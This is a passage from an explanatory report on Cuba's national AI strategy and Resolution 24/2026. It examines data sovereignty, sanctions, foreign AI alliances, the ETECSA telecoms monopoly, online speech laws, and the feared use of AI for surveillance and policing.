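The case for the gradual introduction that Arevich has promised is stronger. An office that cleans up its records before it buys software will make fewer mistakes, and a pilot in one ministry can expose errors before they reach the whole country. The timetable also allows time to fix the rules. Silva Santos reported that the resolution will be reviewed after one year, around November 2027, just before the pilots are due. The reviewers will have only preparatory work to judge, but MINCOM would still have time to add a way for citizens to ask for explanations and contest decisions.

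## How does the Strategy bear on sovereignty and on state control of information?

The government treats control of the data and machines behind automated decisions as a matter of technological sovereignty. Arevich has called this sovereignty a goal of the whole Digital Transformation Policy, according to Radio Rebelde's *Cuba promotes digital transformation to achieve technological sovereignty*, and Cubadebate lists it among the guiding concerns of Resolution 24/2026.

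Sovereignty here covers an industrial aim and a security aim, and both already appeared in the 2019 rules on computerisation. Guerrillero reported that Decree 359 promotes Cuban software, exports and import substitution, while Decree 360 deals with the secure use of technology and the defence of "national cyberspace". The planned Cuban cloud mainly serves the security aim. OnCubaNews reported that Arevich described it on television as a secure place to store and link the country's most important data.

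The aims of keeping data in Cuba and supporting Cuban software can conflict. A ministry that runs a free foreign model on its own server in Havana keeps its files in the country but does little for Cuban software. If it uses SocIA, which its makers call a "sovereign platform", according to CiberCuba, it supports a Cuban company. But if SocIA sends requests to a model abroad, the ministry's files leave the country.

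### Sanctions and foreign AI services

The government's main argument for self-reliance is that the United States can cut Cuba off. In a speech on 17 June 2026, published as *Cuba no necesita más dilaciones, necesita soluciones*, Díaz-Canel said that US executive orders of 29 January and 1 May had tightened the embargo and added secondary sanctions, which penalize companies from other countries that do business with Cuba.

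Fernando Ortega Cabrera, director of educational technology at the Ministry of Education, told a 2025 congress that many AI technologies were unavailable in Cuba because of the US embargo. The account of his remarks by Cuba's Ministry of Communications (2025) does not name any unavailable service or cite any US rule.

A US company may keep a chatbot out of Cuba because the law forbids it to offer the service there, or it may choose to because checking customers against the sanctions would cost more than it could earn in a poor market. Users in Havana would see the same refusal in both cases, but a change in US law would be certain to remove only the legal obstacle. Secondary sanctions make the cause even harder to identify, since a European or Asian company might stay away to protect its American business. The embargo is therefore a plausible explanation for missing AI services, but Ortega's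 remark does not establish that it explains the absence of any particular one.

The evidence of US obstruction is better in infrastructure. In November 2022 the US Department of Justice recommended that regulators refuse a request to extend an undersea fibre-optic cable to Cuba, according to *Freedom on the Net 2024*, an annual assessment by the US organisation Freedom House. The department objected that ETECSA, the state telecoms monopoly, would control the Cuban connection. The case supports the Cuban government's complaint, but it also shows that the monopoly can hinder new connections.

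Some of the obstacles are domestic. Cuba itself imposes the high taxes on AI products that Piad Morffis criticised, and experts cited in CiberCuba's *Cuba opens ETECSA's data centers to foreign investment* blame the country's digital lag on an overcentralised economy as well as sanctions.

### Where data must stay and who can inspect the systems

Resolution 24/2026 turns part of the idea of sovereignty into rules for state offices. According to 14ymedio, data on citizens and the public administration must remain on national infrastructure or on infrastructure governed by "sovereign agreements". The Cuban state must also be able to audit and control the AI systems that these offices use.

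The data clause would affect ordinary office work. An official who pastes a benefit application into a foreign chatbot sends the applicant's details to a server abroad, which the clause forbids unless an agreement covers that server. A ministry could still run a downloaded model on its own computers, but Cuba ranks last of 19 countries for computing in the regional index, so few offices are likely to have suitable machines.

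The exception for sovereign agreements may be meant to deal with that shortage. 14ymedio's account does not define "sovereign agreement," which could mean a treaty with a friendly government or a contract in which a foreign company accepts Cuban conditions. A contract might offer much weaker protection, because the company's own government could still order it to hand over records. In June 2026 Prime Minister Manuel Marrero announced a national framework for data governance and AI, which would be a suitable place to define the term.

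The audit clause could require only that inspectors see records of what officials typed and what the system answered. It could also require that they examine the model itself, which companies that sell access over the internet rarely allow. Under this stricter reading, many foreign services would be off limits to Cuban ministries even if the US lifted every sanction.

There is a sound case for both clauses. A government that cannot inspect a system has to trust the supplier's word that it is secure, and one whose records are stored abroad can lose access to them in a dispute. But neither clause, as reported, limits what Cuban authorities do with the data at home. Citizens have to rely for such limits on Law 149/2022, which has broad exemptions for public order and security.

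### How self-reliant is Cuban AI?

According to the Ministerio de Comunicaciones, Cuba has formed AI alliances with foreign organisations, mostly in China and Russia, to learn from them. The best-documented is the AI Alliance Network, which brings together organisations from the BRICS countries (a group led by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and elsewhere. Havana's Science and Technology Park joined as a founding member in late 2024.

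Guerrillero reported that the Russian state bank Sberbank supports the network. Its members include Russia's AI Alliance, an AI research institute in Shanghai, an industry association in Shenzhen and organisations from Iran, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Serbia and Chile. The network is voluntary and informal. According to Torralbas, the park's president, it owns no property and has no rights or obligations of its own, and its members are not liable for one another's commitments.

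Cuba gives up little independence under this arrangement, but it is guaranteed very few benefits. Membership alone gives it no right, for example, to use a Russian or Chinese data centre. Torralbas hopes for shared knowledge, joint projects and access to finance, and the Cuban side proposed a common fund to pay for research.

The Cuban AI Consortium is the domestic side of this alliance. Published accounts of its launch differ. The Ministerio de Comunicaciones reported that it was officially launched at UCiencia 2025, a scientific convention in Varadero, with Arevich presiding. CiberCuba's *The Cuban regime aims to develop a "sovereign" artificial intelligence* (2025) says the Consortium's creation was announced on the opening day of the Havana International Fair. The Varadero event had taken place by early November 2025 and was probably earlier, so the fair probably introduced the Consortium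 to a wider public.

The Consortium has 22 founding members, but neither account lists them all. Torralbas said its purpose was to connect Cuban teams that were working in isolation, and he stressed training models on the country's own language and circumstances. He gave the example of Cecilia, the University of Havana's model, whose developers want it to understand Cuban Spanish better.

The work with Chinese universities was at an earlier stage when last reported. OnCubaNews reported that, at the January 2025 meeting with Díaz-Canel, Caballero described a project between the University of Camagüey and other Cuban and Chinese universities to create an international AI research institute. She presented it mainly as an opportunity to develop people's skills.

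Funding is a more serious test of Cuba's self-reliance. In June 2026 Marrero told the National Assembly that Cuba would allow foreign investment to expand ETECSA's data centres, as part of a package of 176 economic and social measures. Private businesses would also be able to sell cloud computing, internet telephony and call-centre services. The government would keep restrictions on infrastructure it considers critical to national security.

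An investor could pay for servers that stay in Cuba and under Cuban law, which would keep the data on national territory, as Resolution 24/2026 requires. If sovereignty means control, CiberCuba therefore overstates the change when it presents the opening to investment as a reversal after decades of defending technological sovereignty under state control. But an investor who also supplied the equipment, spare parts and technicians would have considerable bargaining power, especially if secondary sanctions deterred competitors.

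Cuba's dependence on a partner varies with what that partner could withdraw. A downloaded model will keep working after a dispute with its developer, while a hosted service can stop the same day. Cuba's universities give it a reasonable chance of adapting existing models to local needs, but its lack of computing power makes independence at every level unrealistic for now.

### ETECSA and the laws on online speech

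The state has extensive control over information without AI, partly because it owns ETECSA, the main route to the internet and the country's only mobile provider. Under Decree 124/2025, ETECSA's monopoly runs until the end of 2036, and the government can extend it in 15-year terms to 2066, according to CiberCuba's *Cuban government extends ETECSA's monopoly until 2036*.

ETECSA can influence what people read by setting prices as well as by blocking sites. Freedom House found in 2024 that foreign sites cost more to use than Cuban ones, and that the company had offered extra data for national sites. ETECSA could similarly make a Cuban AI assistant cheaper to use than a foreign one. In May 2025 it limited ordinary data plans and charged far more than the monthly minimum wage for extra data. After protests, it offered students a cheaper option.

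Several laws restrict what people can publish:

- **Decree-Law 370**, part of the 2019 package, allows fines and the confiscation of equipment over online posts. Prisoners Defenders, an organisation that campaigns for political prisoners, still lists it among the laws that the authorities misuse, according to Translating Cuba's *Cuba Operates a Digital Surveillance System Against Dissent, Prisoners Defenders Reports*.
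- **Decree-Law 35**, in force since August 2021, obliges telecommunications providers to censor content without judicial oversight, Freedom House found. Providers that do not comply can be fined or lose their licences, and they must give information to MINCOM, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Telecommunications clampdown in Cuba*. A related resolution treats "fake news" and slander that harms the country's prestige as cybersecurity threats.
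- **The Social Communication Law**, which the National Assembly passed in 2023 and which took effect in October 2024, contains vague limits on content. In November 2024 the government introduced inspectors whose duties include monitoring online content.

The penal code sets heavier penalties for some offences when they are committed online. In September 2024 José Manuel Barreiro Rouco, an opposition figure, was sentenced to two and a half years for sharing memes about Cuban leaders in a private WhatsApp group. In January 2025 a court sentenced Félix Daniel Pérez Ruiz to five years in prison for a Facebook post that criticised the government and encouraged a demonstration. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* reports both cases.

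That edition gives Cuba 21 points out of 100 and classes its internet as not free. The score rose by one point because, unlike in earlier years, the authorities did not block social media platforms during the period. Independent news sites, including 14ymedio, remained blocked. To read 14ymedio's criticism of Resolution 24/2026, Cubans may therefore need a virtual private network, which hides the sites a user visits from the internet provider.

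Other measures are less encouraging. The Cuban Institute for Freedom of Expression and the Press (ICLEP) recorded 1,188 violations in 2025, up from 768 in 2024, according to its *Cuba Tightens Control* (2026). This is compatible with Freedom House's finding, because Freedom House's edition covers only the internet and ends in May 2025, while ICLEP counted incidents of every kind through December. In April 2026, Reporters Without Borders ranked Cuba 160th of 180 countries for press freedom, according to CiberCuba's *Cuba, the second worst country in America for press freedom* (2026).

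### Does the Strategy extend control over content?

Soon after the government approved the Strategy, the state television discussion programme *Mesa Redonda* devoted an episode to it, the Policy and the Agenda. Jorge Legañoa, vice-president of the state's Institute of Information and Social Communication, asked what the more than eight million Cubans online were consuming and producing. He said most of what they saw on their phones came from transnational platforms, and that this content was mostly "colonising" and went against the logic of Cuban socialism, OnCubaNews reported.

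Legañoa also regretted that citizens now generated the news while the media were left to interpret it. He proposed more Cuban content and better digital skills, so that phones would help citizens rather than harm them. In OnCubaNews's account, he did not call for censorship or describe a role for AI in it.

His remarks show how one official understood the digital programme, but they are poor evidence of what the Strategy provides. The OECD's summary sets out no rules on content under the social communication axis, and the awareness activities and forums it mentions would not require censorship. "Digital content" is an axis of the wider Policy, whose concerns are easily mistaken for the Strategy's. The summary mentions no new state power over speech, though it may omit parts of the Strategy.

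The government's communication plans could still make use of AI. Staff from Legañoa's institute took part in the Varadero event where the Consortium was launched, and AI could contribute a great deal to social communication, according to the ministry's report. CiberCuba's *Díaz-Canel says that Cuba accepts the challenge of social media* reports that Díaz-Canel's political communication strategy includes an agreement with Russia to develop AI. He said the government would fight on social media "to win". Language models could help the government write and translate posts cheaply, but CiberCuba's report does not establish that the agreement covers this use.

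### Surveillance and policing

Critics are more worried that AI will make surveillance easier. Prisoners Defenders says surveillance in Cuba already operates without judicial authorisation or clear limits. Only 10 of the 200 people it surveyed said they had experienced no interference with their online devices, according to Latin America Reports' *New report highlights pervasive digital surveillance in Cuba*.

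The organisation concludes that monitoring is widespread among Cubans who use digital services. The survey cannot support this without evidence that its respondents resembled other Cubans. Because the organisation works with political prisoners, it is likely to reach people the authorities already watch. Respondents also cannot always tell deliberate interference from a bad connection.

The organisation says surveillance on this scale takes a huge amount of money and staff. Software that transcribes calls, sorts posts by topic or links accounts to names would reduce the labour, which helps explain the fear of AI. MINCOM both leads the Strategy and receives information from providers under Decree-Law 35. This makes misuse easier to imagine, but it does not show that the ministry has applied AI to that information.

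The evidence of AI use is strongest in police work. In its account of the January 2025 meeting with Díaz-Canel, MINCOM places face and fingerprint recognition under defence and internal order. Face recognition systems convert a face into a set of numbers and search a database for similar sets. If one comparison in 100,000 produced a false match, a search of eight million photographs would return about 80 innocent people, so the police would need other evidence before acting on a match.

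It is doubtful whether the Strategy itself makes policing a priority. CiberCuba's *Díaz-Canel trusts in Artificial Intelligence for "continuity" to achieve results* says it does, citing the Presidency's website, but neither the OECD's nor the regional index's list of priority sectors includes criminal investigation. The same CiberCuba passage dates the Strategy's approval to May 2024, which supports the date inferred from the cabinet agreement.

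OnCubaNews, citing Granma, listed criminal investigation, health, transport and public administration among the areas where AI projects were already under way. CiberCuba's list of priorities includes the same four areas, most likely because someone confused existing projects with planned priorities. Until the government publishes a clearer statement, it is safer to say that Cuban investigators are developing or using AI than that the Strategy requires them to.

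### The government's reply

Officials answer fears about misuse by pointing to ethics and data protection. On *Mesa Redonda*, Arevich promised that algorithms designed in Cuba would be tested under rigorous rules, and said that they must not be used "to denigrate the integrity of the human being". The Strategy's principles of privacy and non-discrimination support these commitments, and Law 149/2022 gives some of them legal force. But these protections are weakest in policing, because the Interior Ministry can adapt the data rules to its own work.

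A data protection law that keeps officials out of patients' files can also restrict criticism, for example by helping an official object to a journalist's photograph. The Inter American Press Association says that Cuba's data protection law and cybercrime rules limit what journalists can publish on social media, especially when they investigate public affairs.

In a podcast that the Ministerio de Comunicaciones reported on, Díaz-Canel said that AI is never neutral and that powerful countries want to use it to impose their dominance. He called for poorer countries to create common rules and make AI "our tool of decolonisation", using it to map inequalities and spread knowledge. In his June 2026 speech, he accused Cuba's opponents of using social networks to damage the Revolution's credibility and confuse the public.

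A model trained mostly on foreign text may handle Cuban speech and history badly, and a small country has little influence over the companies that build the leading systems. These concerns are reasonable, and Cecilia is a sensible response to them. But they are a much weaker defence of the speech laws, because many of the people those laws punish are Cubans writing about Cuba. The University of Havana can improve a Cuban model without the state blocking Cuban news sites or imprisoning people for their posts.
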